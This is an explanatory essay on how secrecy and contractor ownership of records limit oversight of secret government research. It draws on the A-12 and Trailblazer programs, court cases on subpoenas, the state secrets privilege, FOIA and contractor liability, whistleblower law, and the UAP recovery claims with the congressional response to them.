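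Cheney seems to have believed what he told Congress. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that Navy investigators found that a forecast of a $1 billion overrun and a one-year delay never reached him during his review. But the companies had seen the gap between plan and performance widen and had not promptly told the Navy. The Los Angeles Times editorial *The Winds of Deception* (1990) said the program's managers knew by April that it was in deep trouble.

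The warning had also reached Cheney's own department. John Betti, the Pentagon's head of procurement, resigned in December 1990 after its inspector general faulted his handling of the overrun. *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (Abba, 2026) examines the role of an official below Betti who supervised Abba, then the department's senior analyst of contract performance.

Secrecy made it easier for the A-12's problems to go unreported to senior officials. Staff working for Cheney and the Secretary of the Navy lacked close access to the project, and its managers had abandoned standard reporting procedures, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down*. But the magazine also blamed staff reluctance to contradict superiors, and reported that someone had filed away and forgotten a report on the problems. Aviation Week (1990) also reported that classification had hindered oversight and that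 the Pentagon had ignored its own warning signs.

More access to Cheney would not have helped Congress. A member with every clearance who questioned him on April 26 would have received a wrong answer that Cheney believed. The useful witnesses were cost analysts several levels below him. To question them, a member would have had to know that they existed and that they disagreed.

In the end, it helped that the two companies had reported markedly different losses on the same contract, which a legislator could notice without knowing anything about stealth. In October 1990 Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, cited this discrepancy when he asked the Department of Defense's inspector general to investigate. The inspector general concluded that the program's survival was in serious doubt.

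The Navy canceled the A-12 contract in January 1991, and the aircraft never flew. By then the Navy expected development to cost $7.5 billion, while the companies expected $5.4 billion, according to GAO's *Naval Aviation*. The government had paid almost $2.7 billion. About half of that had bought it the data behind six design and management reviews, along with material the companies had submitted to meet more than 2,700 requirements. It demanded the other half back because it had not accepted the work, and the dispute went to court.

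### Trailblazer and ThinThread

The people in charge of the NSA's Trailblazer program heard the bad news and disagreed with it, whereas those in charge of the A-12 had not heard it. Trailblazer was a large effort, begun around 2000, to find useful intelligence in the growing volume of digital communications. SAIC, the company that owned Hicks, became its main contractor. A small team inside the NSA had already built a cheaper system called ThinThread for much the same purpose, but the agency's leaders chose Trailblazer.

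Diane Roark monitored the NSA as a House Intelligence Committee staffer. She had the clearance and enough technical knowledge to compare ThinThread with Trailblazer, and she argued for ThinThread in that job. In September 2002, after she had retired, she and three former NSA employees complained to the Pentagon's inspector general that the agency was wasting money on Trailblazer. The auditors' report, finished in December 2004, supported important parts of the complaint, but it was classified, and the public got only a heavily censored copy in 2011.

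Hayden, who had chosen Trailblazer while director of the NSA, acknowledged to the Senate in 2005 that it was well over budget and behind schedule. The NSA abandoned it in 2006. Congress therefore had at least one informed skeptic on its staff about four years before the program ended, and for more than a year it also had auditors who shared some of her concerns.

This does not prove that ThinThread would have worked. Three of the people who complained had helped to create it, and the NSA's leaders doubted that it could handle the agency's full volume of data. The censored audit leaves out too much for an outsider to settle the technical question. The episode is stronger evidence about Congress, because Roark had almost everything Rockefeller lacked and still could not change the decision. As an aide, she could advise members but could not vote to cut off the money.

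### Who the contractors are

Congress lacked even basic numbers on some questions. At a Senate hearing in June 2014, Senator Thomas Carper said that "we do not have the full picture" of who was working for the intelligence agencies as contractors, or why. The Senate published the hearing's record almost two years later, and the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Oversight of Intelligence Community Contractors* (2016) quoted him then. Senators also asked in writing why the agencies had classified the number of contractors and the cost of their contracts.

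The hearing followed a GAO study of contractors at the civilian intelligence agencies. GAO had been asked how far the agencies relied on contractors for professional and management support, what rules and safeguards the agencies had, and whether they could keep their own staff, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO to Issue Report on Intelligence Contractors*. These are sensible questions about a workforce, but a senator would not learn from the answers what a company had discovered or which records it had kept.

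GAO did have better access than before. Intelligence agencies had long resisted its audits, but a 2011 directive created what GAO's witness called "a presumption of cooperation" and ended blanket refusals. He thought the agencies' responses to the study were solid. Stephanie O'Sullivan, the second-ranking official at ODNI, told the senators that agencies "need outside eyes" to find their problems, comparing them to a writer who rereads a term paper fifty times and keeps missing the same typo.

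Still, GAO mostly avoided intelligence operations and sources and methods, and concentrated on management questions such as staffing. Such a study can show that an agency depends too much on contractors, but it is much less likely to show that the agency's satellite cannot take pictures through clouds.

### Open programs fail too

Open programs also run late and over budget, and their managers also hide bad news, so secrecy does not explain all of these problems. GAO's 1992 review found much the same problems in secret and open programs. The FBI's Virtual Case File, an unclassified computer system for managing investigations, failed in the same years as Trailblazer, and SAIC was the main contractor for both.

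Zegart doubts that oversight would improve much even if the agencies told Congress everything at once. She thinks members would still lack the expertise to ask good questions, and the intelligence committees would still not control the money. The satellite dispute supports her view, since those senators knew enough to oppose the program and still lost.

Secrecy makes more difference to what happens after a project goes wrong. Outside computer scientists publicly criticized the FBI's plans in 2004, and the Justice Department's inspector general published an audit early in 2005, around the time the bureau abandoned the system. Any member of Congress could read both and question the FBI director about them. The Trailblazer audit ended at about the same time, but only people with the right access could read the report, so a member without a cleared aide gained little from it.

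The A-12 fits both views. Optimistic companies and cautious subordinates could have misled a Secretary of Defense about an open program too, but more officials would have had a chance to correct him before he testified. The problems still became known soon, because the aircraft had a price ceiling and a date for its first flight, and the companies had to tell the Navy once they were going to miss both. A research study often has neither, and the company can deliver its report on time whether or not the idea works.

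## What happens when outsiders ask the company

A committee that cannot get a clear answer from an agency can question the contractor directly. Someone the contractor has harmed can sue it, a reporter can request records of its work, and an employee can come forward. But courts, agencies and the companies can block each of these efforts, sometimes to protect national security and sometimes only because the papers belong to a private firm.

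### A company that was ready to answer

In 1976 a House subcommittee chaired by John Moss was investigating how often the government tapped telephones without a warrant in the name of national security. The FBI relied on AT&T for these taps. It sent the company a letter identifying each line and asking for another line to carry the calls to a monitoring station. In June the subcommittee's parent committee issued a subpoena for all the letters. AT&T gathered copies and was ready to hand them over, according to the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1976). (The D.C. Circuit is a federal appeals court in Washington.)

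The administration offered the memoranda behind the wiretaps instead of the letters. The memoranda gave the purpose of each tap, which the letters did not. The FBI would show the subcommittee copies of the foreign intelligence memoranda, with names replaced by phrases such as "Middle Eastern diplomat". The two sides came close to a deal but could not agree on who would check that the editing was honest. The subcommittee wanted three staff members with security clearances, two of them formerly of the FBI or CIA, to compare a sample with the originals and take notes away. The White House offered to let Moss see the originals, but not the staff. It then proposed that the Attorney General check the edits, with a right of appeal to the president.

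The talks failed on July 22, and President Ford told AT&T not to comply. In his letter, which is in the White House folder *American Telephone and Telegraph Subpoena, 6/76 (2)* (1976), he argued that AT&T was "an agent of the United States" because it had received secret information only to do work under contract. On that view, a subpoena to the company was a subpoena to the president. AT&T still seemed likely to obey the subpoena the next day, so the Justice Department sued to stop it. On July 30 a judge permanently barred the company from handing over the letters without the executive branch's permission. The White House welcomed the decision in its *Notice to the Press* (1976).

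The government made an unusually specific security argument. The letters had been scattered among AT&T's local companies, and nobody outside the Justice Department had a full set until AT&T assembled one for the subpoena. A full set would identify the people the FBI was watching and show, by omission, which foreign agents it had missed. House rules allowed any of the 435 members to see the subcommittee's papers, though Moss said that few ever asked and that those who did could not make copies. These were good reasons to keep the letters out of circulation, but not to stop three cleared investigators from looking at a few memoranda inside the FBI.

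The appeals court at first declined to choose a winner and sent the two sides back to negotiate. It kept the ban in place, except for letters about domestic taps, which the government had not claimed were dangerous to release. When the case returned, the D.C. Circuit (1977) rejected both sides' claims to absolute authority. The executive had claimed complete discretion over national security. The subcommittee had argued that no court could interfere with its subpoena because of the Speech or Debate Clause, which protects legislators from having to answer in court for their legislative work.

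The court then ordered a test of a compromise. Subcommittee staff would pick 10 unedited memoranda at random from two sample years and compare them with the edited versions. The Justice Department could replace an especially sensitive memorandum, but only after justifying the replacement to a judge in private. The ban on AT&T would stay in place at least until the procedure had been tried and proved inadequate. The court said it would reassess what Congress needed if the check exposed cheating.

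The subcommittee had asked for a quarter of the 217 foreign intelligence memoranda for those years. If the department had misdescribed 22 of the 217, a random sample of 10 would miss all 22 about a third of the time, while a random quarter of the collection would almost certainly include at least one.

The court left open the largest question, whether a president can ever have the final say over what a company gives Congress. It did establish that a committee cannot avoid a dispute over secrecy by going to the contractor. Still, the company's role helped Congress a little. If only the Justice Department had held the letters, it could have refused the request and waited, but AT&T had copies and was willing to produce them, so the government had to persuade a judge.

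A firm that hopes for another research contract may be less willing to comply with a subpoena. If it refuses, the usual remedy is a vote of the full House or Senate to cite it for contempt, followed by a criminal prosecution. The prosecutors work for the executive branch, which may welcome the refusal. The security objection in the AT&T case would have applied equally to papers in a government safe, but a firm's refusal for its own reasons is an obstacle only because the firm has the papers.

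### The A-12 in court

A lawsuit can force a company or an agency to produce documents and answer questions under oath. The government can limit this with the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of a lawsuit if revealing it would harm national security. The leading case is *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three civilian contractors had died during a test flight of a B-29 bomber, and their widows wanted the Air Force's accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it, and the widows had to continue their lawsuit without it.

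The dispute over the A-12, the Navy's canceled stealth aircraft, was harder because the secrets concerned the main question. The Navy wanted back about $1.35 billion it had paid for work it never accepted. General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas sued to challenge the cancellation. They argued that the government had learned how to build stealth aircraft from the B-2 and F-117A but had not shared that knowledge with them. Courts had held that an agency may not silently withhold "superior knowledge" that a contractor vitally needs and cannot easily discover, so the argument, if true, could have excused the companies' failure.

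To test the argument, the companies had to find out what the government knew. The Supreme Court described their attempt in *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011). The government gave ten members of the companies' legal team access to the B-2 and F-117A programs, and four of them could see even the most sensitive parts. In March 1993 the Air Force claimed the privilege over other stealth technology. That month a former Navy official, answering questions from both sides before trial, revealed military secrets that neither legal team had permission to know. Copies of the testimony circulated for a month before security officials noticed. Another witness revealed more in July.

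The Air Force then warned that even harmless-looking questions could expose covert programs, and the trial judge ended the inquiry. The judge thought each side had enough evidence for a persuasive case, but that a ruling on the issue would be a sham with so many decisive facts hidden. The companies won $1.2 billion at one point, but without that defense they eventually lost after a series of appeals.

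In 2011 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out that result. The justices held that if secrecy prevents a court from judging a plausible defense, the court cannot fairly rule on the claim either, and should leave the money and property where they were when the suit began. Justice Scalia called this "rough, very rough, equity". Under this rule, the companies would not have to return the $1.35 billion, and the government would not have to pay them $1.2 billion. Since the companies had spent $3.88 billion and received $2.68 billion, both sides would be left with large losses.

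The ruling assumed that the government had a duty to share its knowledge, and the case went back to the lower courts. The parties settled in 2014, after more than twenty years, before any court had decided whether the government had withheld information that might have saved the aircraft.

The security case for the privilege was strong here because secrets had already leaked under a judge's supervision. Even claiming the privilege can reveal information. The justices noted that the Air Force kept invoking it after sharing information about the B-2 and F-117A, which suggested that other secret stealth programs existed. They also thought companies would rarely invent a defense to provoke a claim of privilege, since the rule requires some real evidence and these companies want future contracts.

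The rule could also affect who keeps research. Suppose the Air Force sues the imaginary sensor firm for its test data, the firm replies that the contract never required delivery, and a court cannot judge that reply without exposing another secret program. The court might leave the data with the firm. The Air Force could still use the security rules to recover classified papers when the contract ends, and the Court allowed for different outcomes in different circumstances. But whoever has the data when the suit begins would have an advantage. The privilege itself protects the government's secrets wherever they are, so it would apply equally to a suit over an agency's own laboratory.

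### When a contractor causes harm

Most secret studies injure nobody, so nobody can sue over them for damages, but equipment can injure people and lead to lawsuits. In 1983 David Boyle, a Marine copilot, survived a helicopter crash off the coast of Virginia but could not get out and drowned. His father sued Sikorsky, the division of United Technologies that had built the helicopter. He argued, among other things, that the escape hatch was useless underwater because it opened outward and water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict.

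The Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988) established a defense for companies in this position. By five votes to four, the justices held that a supplier of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

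The majority reasoned that choosing a military design means weighing safety against combat effectiveness, and that juries should not second-guess officials' choices. Companies would also pass the cost of lawsuits on to the government through higher prices. The defense does not cover every government purchase. An official who orders a standard helicopter by model number has expressed no view on the design of its hatch, so the manufacturer can still be sued over that design.

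The warning requirement matters most for secret research. Without it, a company might lose the contract by reporting a danger and would be safe from lawsuits if it kept quiet. The requirement gives a company that wants the defense a reason to tell the government about dangers only its engineers know of. It covers only dangers in using the equipment, so it doesn't affect a contractor that hides a cost overrun or an unfavorable performance test.

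Two rulings in 2026 limited how far contractors can share the government's legal protection. Both apply to companies doing government work, though neither involved secret research. In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, a man held by immigration authorities at a detention center GEO ran in Colorado challenged its work rules. Detainees cleaned common areas without pay, under threat of up to 72 hours in solitary confinement, or did other jobs for $1 a day. GEO relied on a 1940 case, *Yearsley*, in which a contractor was not liable for washing away farmland because the government had lawfully ordered the work. The Supreme Court held in February that this rule is a defense and does not give a contractor immunity from suit. A company that fails to get a case dismissed under *Yearsley* must therefore usually wait until after trial to appeal on that ground.

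In April 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, a case about a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomber worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, which provided services at the base. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him as instructed, and that he had built the bomb on the base with tools he did not need for his job. Winston Hencely, a soldier who was badly wounded when he confronted the bomber, sued Fluor under South Carolina law. A lower court blocked the suit because it arose from combat activities. The justices disagreed, six to three, holding that the military had neither ordered nor authorized Fluor's conduct.

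A contractor that goes beyond its instructions is therefore easier to sue than the government, and a suit can bring out documents that Congress never asked for. With secret work, however, the instructions may be classified. A firm relying on *Boyle*, the defense for private contractors, would have to show what officials approved and what it told them, and the injured person would want to dispute both. If the government claimed the privilege over the specifications, a jury might hear only part of the evidence, or the case might end before anyone could test the defense.

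### Requests for records

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, but not from a private company. *Forsham v. Harris* shows how much research this can exclude.

The case concerned the University Group Diabetes Program, a group of private doctors and scientists who followed more than 1,000 patients for five to eight years. Federal grants of about $15 million paid for the whole study. In 1970 the group reported that one common diabetes drug increased the risk of death from heart disease, and it later reported more heart disease among patients taking another. Other doctors doubted the results and asked to see the data, more than 55 million records. When the group refused, they asked the government for the data.

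The agency that had paid for the study had a right to inspect the data and could have taken permanent custody of them, but it had done neither. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court therefore ruled against the doctors. The public can request a document only after an agency has created or obtained it, and the Court held that this is true even if an agency paid for the work, could have demanded the data or relied on the published results. The Food and Drug Administration later audited the study and copied a small sample of the data, which the agency made available.

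FOIA Wiki's *Major Supreme Court FOIA Cases* summarizes the decision as covering contractors as well as researchers with grants. That is a fair reading, because the Court relied on the group being a private organization that the government did not control. Congress has since made two exceptions. A 1998 law lets the public request some grant-funded research data that agencies used in making rules. Since 2007, the act has also covered records that a contractor keeps for an agency as part of managing the agency's files. Neither exception would normally cover test data that the sensor firm produced and kept for itself.

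The barrier in *Forsham* had no security purpose, and none of the diabetes data were secret. The Court was following Congress's choice to leave private researchers in charge of their own records. One argument for that choice is that researchers might avoid public money if accepting it opened all their files to rivals. But the barrier also hurt the government. When the official in charge of drug safety later ordered one of the drugs off the market, he put little weight on the study and agreed that the missing data cast considerable doubt on its conclusions.

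Even after a company delivers its papers to an agency, the public may not be able to get them under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts properly classified information and, separately, confidential business information that companies give the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court rejected an older test that required proof of substantial competitive harm. A company can use this exemption to protect unclassified designs and prices, but not to withhold a report that contains neither just because it is embarrassing.

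This barrier also exists because the information came from a private firm. It helps persuade companies to give the government details they would otherwise withhold, which can indirectly serve security. But if an agency's own engineers had drawn the same design, the agency might have to release it, unless it was classified or another exemption applied. Requesters can challenge a refusal in court, which is how some of the Pentagon's AI contracts became public.

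### The names behind MKULTRA

Intelligence agencies can also withhold the names of people who did research for them. Between 1953 and 1966 the CIA paid for MKULTRA, a program to develop chemical, biological and radiological materials for controlling human behavior. The agency started it because it feared that the Soviet Union and China were getting ahead in brainwashing and interrogation. Researchers secretly gave dangerous drugs, including LSD, to people who had not agreed to take them, and at least two people died.

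The CIA divided the program into 149 subprojects, which it gave to universities, research foundations and similar bodies. At least 80 institutions and 185 private researchers took part. Because the money came indirectly, many did not know they were working for the CIA. In 1977, after the program became public, the lawyer John Sims and the physician Sidney Wolfe requested its grant proposals, its contracts and the names of everyone who did the research.

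The CIA released the proposals and contracts. It also named the institutions that agreed to be identified, but withheld the names of the 21 that did not and of all 185 researchers, as the appeals court explained in *Sims v. Central Intelligence Agency*. The CIA relied on a 1947 law that made its director responsible for protecting "intelligence sources and methods". It could not rely on classification because it had already declassified the disputed information, as the Justice Department noted in its commentary on the case.

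The appeals court held that a researcher counted as a source only if the CIA needed to promise confidentiality to get that kind of information. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court rejected this test and held that a source is anyone who provides, or is engaged to provide, information the agency needs for its foreign intelligence work. The MKULTRA researchers qualified because their work helped the CIA understand what other governments might do with drugs and similar weapons.

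In *CIA v. Sims*, the Supreme Court justices worried that sources would stop talking if a judge could later decide that a promise of secrecy had been unnecessary. They also pointed out that a foreign government could learn which research mattered to the CIA just from finding out that the agency subscribed to an obscure technical journal. The agency could withhold the names of institutions too, because someone who knew the field might work out which scientists there had taken part.

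These are good reasons to protect a scientist who reports on a foreign weapons laboratory, but they are weaker for an American researcher whom the agency paid to run experiments at home, in a program that had ended more than a decade before the request. The names were also the most useful information for anyone trying to find surviving notes or the people experimented on. The rule lets an agency treat its research contractors as intelligence sources, so outsiders may learn what a contract was for but not who might still have the results. It applies even when the agency holds the information itself, as the CIA did with these names.

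### Employees who come forward

An insider can tell Congress things that no outsider would know to request. Agency and contractor employees sign a secrecy agreement with the government before getting access to classified information. Congress has put conditions on these agreements since the late 1980s, and the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 made those conditions permanent. The standard government form must state that it does not override existing rights to communicate with Congress or report wrongdoing to an inspector general, or other legal protections for whistleblowers.

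The act allows a different form for people who work on intelligence activities but are not government employees. That form must make clear that it does not bar disclosures to Congress that are "essential to reporting a substantial violation of law". A contractor's engineer who signed it could therefore report a crime. The clause would not clearly cover a report that the company's sensor does not work, a failure that may be legal but that a committee needs to know about.

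Under either form, an insider may give secret papers to a congressional aide only if the aide has the right clearance and a need to know. This is a reasonable precaution, since an insider may not know which aides have access or what else a document would reveal. But an insider who doesn't know the rules can break the law when trying to report a crime.

It is usually safer to go through an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from inside it. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, an employee of an intelligence agency or its contractor can take an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find the concern credible or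 does not forward it accurately, the employee may go to the committees directly, but must first notify the agency head through the inspector general and follow instructions for contacting the committees securely.

An urgent concern can be a serious abuse, a violation of law or a false statement to Congress about an intelligence activity, but not a difference of opinion about policy. Most of Congress may learn very little even from a complaint that an inspector general supports, as happened with the classified audit of Trailblazer.

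Despite its name, the 1998 act did not itself protect people from retaliation. Those protections came separately and depend on the agency as well as the employer. Congress first protected employees of defense contractors in 1986. In 2013 it strengthened that law, extended it to subcontractors, and set up a trial program for contractors at civilian agencies. The program became permanent in 2016. Both laws cover disclosures to members of Congress about matters such as gross waste on a contract. An employee whom a company punishes for such a disclosure complains to the inspector general, and can later sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury.

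This is better in one respect than what most civil servants have, because a Pentagon official who suffers retaliation normally goes through the Office of Special Counsel and an administrative board, without a jury trial. But both contractor laws exclude disclosures about the activities of intelligence agencies. For years the staff of intelligence contractors had little protection. A presidential directive in 2012 and a law in 2014 protected the agencies' own employees but largely left out contractors' staff. Congress extended the 2014 law to contractors' staff in January 2018, but it left enforcement to the president and gave them no comparable right to sue.

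Agencies can also retaliate by revoking a worker's clearance. A company may have no other job for an engineer who can no longer read classified documents, and courts seldom review an agency's judgment about whom to trust with secrets. The government justifies this by saying that judges are poorly placed to assess the risk. Since 2014 the law has forbidden agencies to revoke a clearance as punishment for a lawful disclosure, and the 2018 change extended this protection to contractor staff, but appeals mostly stay inside the executive branch.

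The company may add its own secrecy agreement to protect trade secrets, a barrier that a government scientist would not face. Federal procurement rules forbid contractors to use such agreements to stop employees from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to an authorized investigator at a federal agency. The rules do not mention Congress. Other laws might still allow an employee to speak to a committee, but the employee would probably need a lawyer to be sure, and a lawyer without a clearance could not hear the classified details.

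Whistleblower protection can also change while the job stays the same. An engineer on a Pentagon contract who reports gross waste to a member of Congress can take her case to a jury if the company fires her for it. If an intelligence agency takes over the contract, as happened with parts of Total Information Awareness, she can no longer count on that right for reporting what she learns under the new agency.

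## The claim that companies hold craft of unknown origin

In May 2022 an intelligence officer named David Grusch filed an urgent concern with the inspector general for the intelligence agencies. He believed that the US government possessed crashed craft of "nonhuman" origin, that companies were involved in studying them, and that officials were keeping the work from Congress. He went public in June 2023 and testified under oath the next month. Nobody has shown the public such a craft. Whether or not the claim is true, it matters for secret research because it helped persuade the Senate to pass a bill under which the government would have taken material from private companies.

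### Firsthand and secondhand testimony

Grusch and two former Navy pilots testified before a House subcommittee on July 26, 2023, about unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP), the government's current term for UFOs. According to the hearing transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena* (2023), one of the pilots, David Fravor, said that in 2004 he and three other aviators saw a smooth white object off the coast of California, which sped away when his jet came within half a mile. The other, Ryan Graves, said that his squadron began detecting unknown objects off Virginia in 2014, and that one passed within 50 feet of a jet. Neither pilot claimed to have seen such an object in a company's possession.

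Grusch's evidence about recovered craft was secondhand. He told the members that he was "speaking to the facts as I have been told them". From 2019 he had worked for a Pentagon task force on UAP, whose director asked him to identify the special access and controlled access programs it needed to see. During that work, people told him about a decades-old program to recover crashed craft and work out how to copy them. He asked for access and did not get it. He said he had interviewed more than 40 people over four years, and that some with firsthand knowledge had gone to the inspector general. Any strong evidence for the claim is in testimony and documents that the public has not seen.

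Grusch sounded more certain about money. When Representative Jared Moskowitz asked how such a program could be funded, Grusch mentioned "misappropriation of funds" and said he had specific knowledge of money going to something other than its stated purpose. He also agreed that companies were overcharging the government and using the extra for hidden work through independent research and development, which is research that companies choose themselves and whose cost they can partly recover as overhead. That funding channel exists, but Grusch did not publicly name a company, contract or amount. He said he had named the companies to the intelligence committees, with which he had spent more than 11 hours.

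He was wrong about at least one rule when he told the subcommittee that the Gang of Eight is supposed to hear about waived programs. The law requires that information to go to the leaders of the defense committees. A party leader could therefore honestly deny knowing about a waived program even if the program exists.

The Pentagon had already replied in June that it had not found "any verifiable information to substantiate" the claims, according to ABC7's *'Investigate these claims': UFO transparency at center of House hearing* (2023).

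### Reid's contract and KONA BLUE

Some of the people behind the modern version of the story had worked on the Defense Intelligence Agency program that Senator Harry Reid sought. The fullest official account is the *Report on the Historical Record of U.S. Government Involvement* (2024) by the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO), the Pentagon body that investigates UAP. Congress provided $22 million for Reid's program in the defense spending acts for fiscal 2008 and 2010. AARO does not name the contractor, but the New York Times reported in 2017 that most of the money went to a company run by Robert Bigelow, a billionaire friend of Reid's.

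The contract called for research in 12 technical areas, such as lift, propulsion and unusual materials. It did not specifically mention UFOs, but the company investigated them with the support of the agency's program manager. It reviewed old Air Force cases, sent out teams and proposed laboratories to examine any recovered material. It also looked into reports of "shadow figures" and "creatures" at a Utah property owned by the head of the company, and planned to hire psychics to study the place. The agency had not requested or specifically authorized this work.

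The company delivered its technical papers, which never went through thorough peer review, and the program ended in 2012. The agency later sent Congress a list of titles, none of which indicated that the contractor had also been looking for creatures in Utah. The episode is good evidence that a company under a government contract can do work that the agency did not order and that Congress does not hear about, but it is not evidence of alien craft.

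After the cancellation, the program's supporters took a similar proposal to the Department of Homeland Security under the name KONA BLUE. They believed the government was hiding alien technology and that a new special access program could take it over and let Congress oversee it. Reid and Senator Joseph Lieberman asked the department to create the program and raised the prospect of more money. The department took the first formal steps but rejected the idea for lack of merit. KONA BLUE never received any data or material.

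Years later, witnesses told AARO that KONA BLUE had been a secret project to hide the recovery of "non-human biologics". As the story was retold, people had come to treat a proposal to look for hidden material as proof that the material existed. Congress could not easily have corrected the story, because officials do not have to report a special access program that they decide not to create. The Deputy Secretary of Defense notified Congress of the proposal only after AARO identified it.

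### The Pentagon's inquiry

AARO interviewed about 30 people for its history. AARO says agencies gave its investigators full access to the secret programs that the witnesses named or described. It found no evidence that the government or any company had ever possessed alien technology. It also found that none of the witnesses had worked on the programs they described, and that the programs that did exist had all been properly reported to the defense or intelligence committees.

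Several of the allegations were about companies. One witness gave a thirdhand account that an organization had held 12 alien craft, in a partnership with the CIA that ended in 1989. Another said he had heard from a senior officer that about 150 people worked on a craft outside government so that the technology could remain proprietary. Others said a company had tried to return material in about 2010 and that a CIA official had stopped the transfer. The former official denied this in a signed statement. Executives, scientists and chief technology officers of the companies witnesses had named met AARO's director and denied on the record that they had ever held or studied such technology.

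These denials are weak evidence by themselves, since a company with something to hide would also deny it. AARO's case is stronger where it could identify what a witness had probably seen or heard. One man had watched an object behave strangely at a military site, and AARO matched the time, place and description to tests of an aircraft or other platform in an ordinary special access program. Another had overheard scientists say that "aliens" were present at a materials test, which AARO thought probably referred to a test unit at that base whose nickname had alien connotations.

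AARO also examined one physical object, a piece of metal that a private UFO group said came from a craft that crashed in the 1940s or 1950s. AARO and a laboratory found that it was a manufactured alloy, mostly magnesium with zinc and bismuth, that may have come from the Air Force. A different organization had tried to copy the metal at the site where a witness said he had discussed the transfer of crash material. AARO thinks people almost certainly mistook this for an attempt to reverse-engineer an alien craft.

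In 2021 officials expanded an intelligence agency's secret controlled access program to cover the reverse engineering of UAP, at the urging of some of the people making the claims. AARO found no justification for the expansion and said the program never recovered anything before officials closed it. Someone who had glimpsed its paperwork could honestly have reported that a secret reverse-engineering program existed.

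Critics objected in The Debrief (2024) that the law had required a detailed history of UAP from government records, but AARO had instead summarized earlier investigations that were themselves flawed. This is a fair complaint about the history's thoroughness, but it does not make the claims about companies more likely to be true. A greater weakness is that AARO belongs to the department under suspicion and publicly identifies witnesses and companies only by number, so outsiders cannot repeat its checks. AARO also left some claims for a second volume, and two people whom witnesses often cited as their sources never gave it official statements.

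Grusch had disputed AARO's conclusions before it published them. At the 2023 hearing, he said AARO's director was wrong to tell Congress that there was no credible evidence, because a few of the people Grusch had interviewed had also spoken to AARO. Both men may have been sincere, since they could have heard the same stories and disagreed about whether to believe them.

At a House hearing in November 2024, members received an anonymous report about a secret program called Immaculate Constellation, which supposedly collected images of UAP. According to *The UAP Disclosure Act* (Yang, 2025), a Pentagon spokesperson denied that the program existed.

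AARO has a much stronger case on the public evidence. It traced several stories to ordinary causes, while the people making the claims have not produced an object or document that confirms them. An outsider still cannot rule out that the inspector general or the intelligence committees have heard something more persuasive.

### The Schumer-Rounds amendment

In July 2023, before AARO had released its findings and shortly before Grusch testified, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, proposed the Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena Disclosure Act as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Senate Democrats' *Schumer, Rounds Introduce New Legislation To Declassify Government Records* (2023) said that publicity about Reid's project had led members and staff to "a vast web of individuals and groups" with stories. The stories varied in credibility,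 but their number convinced some in Congress that the executive branch was hiding something.

The sponsors copied much of their plan from a 1992 law on records of President Kennedy's assassination. The U.S. Senate's *Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena Disclosure Act of 2023* (2023) would have the National Archives collect government records about UAP and require agencies to justify keeping any of them secret. The president would appoint a review board of nine citizens, subject to Senate approval, including a scientist or engineer, a historian and an economist. Nobody who had worked on a program to recover or study craft of unknown origin could serve. Members would get security clearances quickly, including access to special access programs, and could hold hearings and subpoena witnesses and documents. The president could overrule the board on executive branch records but would have to explain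 why in writing.

The board would have addressed two problems that committees face with secret research. Its members would have had both access and independence, and its scientists could have read the documents themselves. It would have closed by September 30, 2030 unless Congress extended it.

The most unusual part was a sentence saying that the government "shall exercise eminent domain" over any recovered technology of unknown origin, or biological evidence of nonhuman intelligence, that private persons or companies controlled. Eminent domain is the government's power to take private property for public use if it pays for it. The definition of such technology included engineering models and processes as well as craft and debris. The company would have had to let the board examine the material, and the board would have decided whether it was of unknown origin "beyond a reasonable doubt".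 That high standard would have given some protection to a company that had invented an unusual alloy itself.

Yang, whose article is sympathetic to the claims, argues that the drafters must have believed in nonhuman visitors, or at least found the idea persuasive enough to act on. But senators who merely thought the question needed an answer could have written the same bill. It required the board to examine the material "should it exist", and the sponsors used similar words about the hidden records.

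Another Senate proposal, Section 1102 of the Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), would have required more of companies. It covered any current or former contractor that held UAP material or information from a secret government program. The contractor would have had 60 days to tell AARO and 180 days to make everything available for inspection. In return, nobody could have prosecuted or sued it for having received the material. This approach was sensible because the government cannot take material back until it knows who has it, and a company is more likely to come forward if doing so is safe.

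The Senate passed both proposals on July 27, the day after Grusch's hearing. The House bill had nothing like the Schumer-Rounds amendment, and House and Senate negotiators removed the amendment's review board, eminent domain power and plan for releasing the remaining secrets in stages. In its explanation of the final bill, Congress listed these cuts but did not give reasons or say who had opposed them. Inside Government Contracts (2023), a law firm's blog, counted the board and the eminent domain power among the amendment's more controversial features and noted that they would have affected private companies most.

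The Archives still got its collection, but each agency now decides which of its own records to release. Schumer called the result a foundation for further action. He and his allies proposed the act again in July 2024 (Congressional Record, 2024). They filed a nearly identical version in July 2025 as an amendment to the fiscal 2026 defense bill, according to *Proposal filed* (2025), a page on a website about nonhuman life.

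### What sections 1687 and 7343 require

The final act also restricts funding. Section 1687 bars spending under the act on any UAP activity with special or restricted access unless the Secretary of Defense has given the details to the Armed Services, Appropriations and Intelligence Committees of both houses and to the four party leaders in Congress (U.S. Congress, 2023). Section 7343 sets the same condition for intelligence money and makes the Director of National Intelligence responsible for informing Congress (U.S. Congress, 2023).

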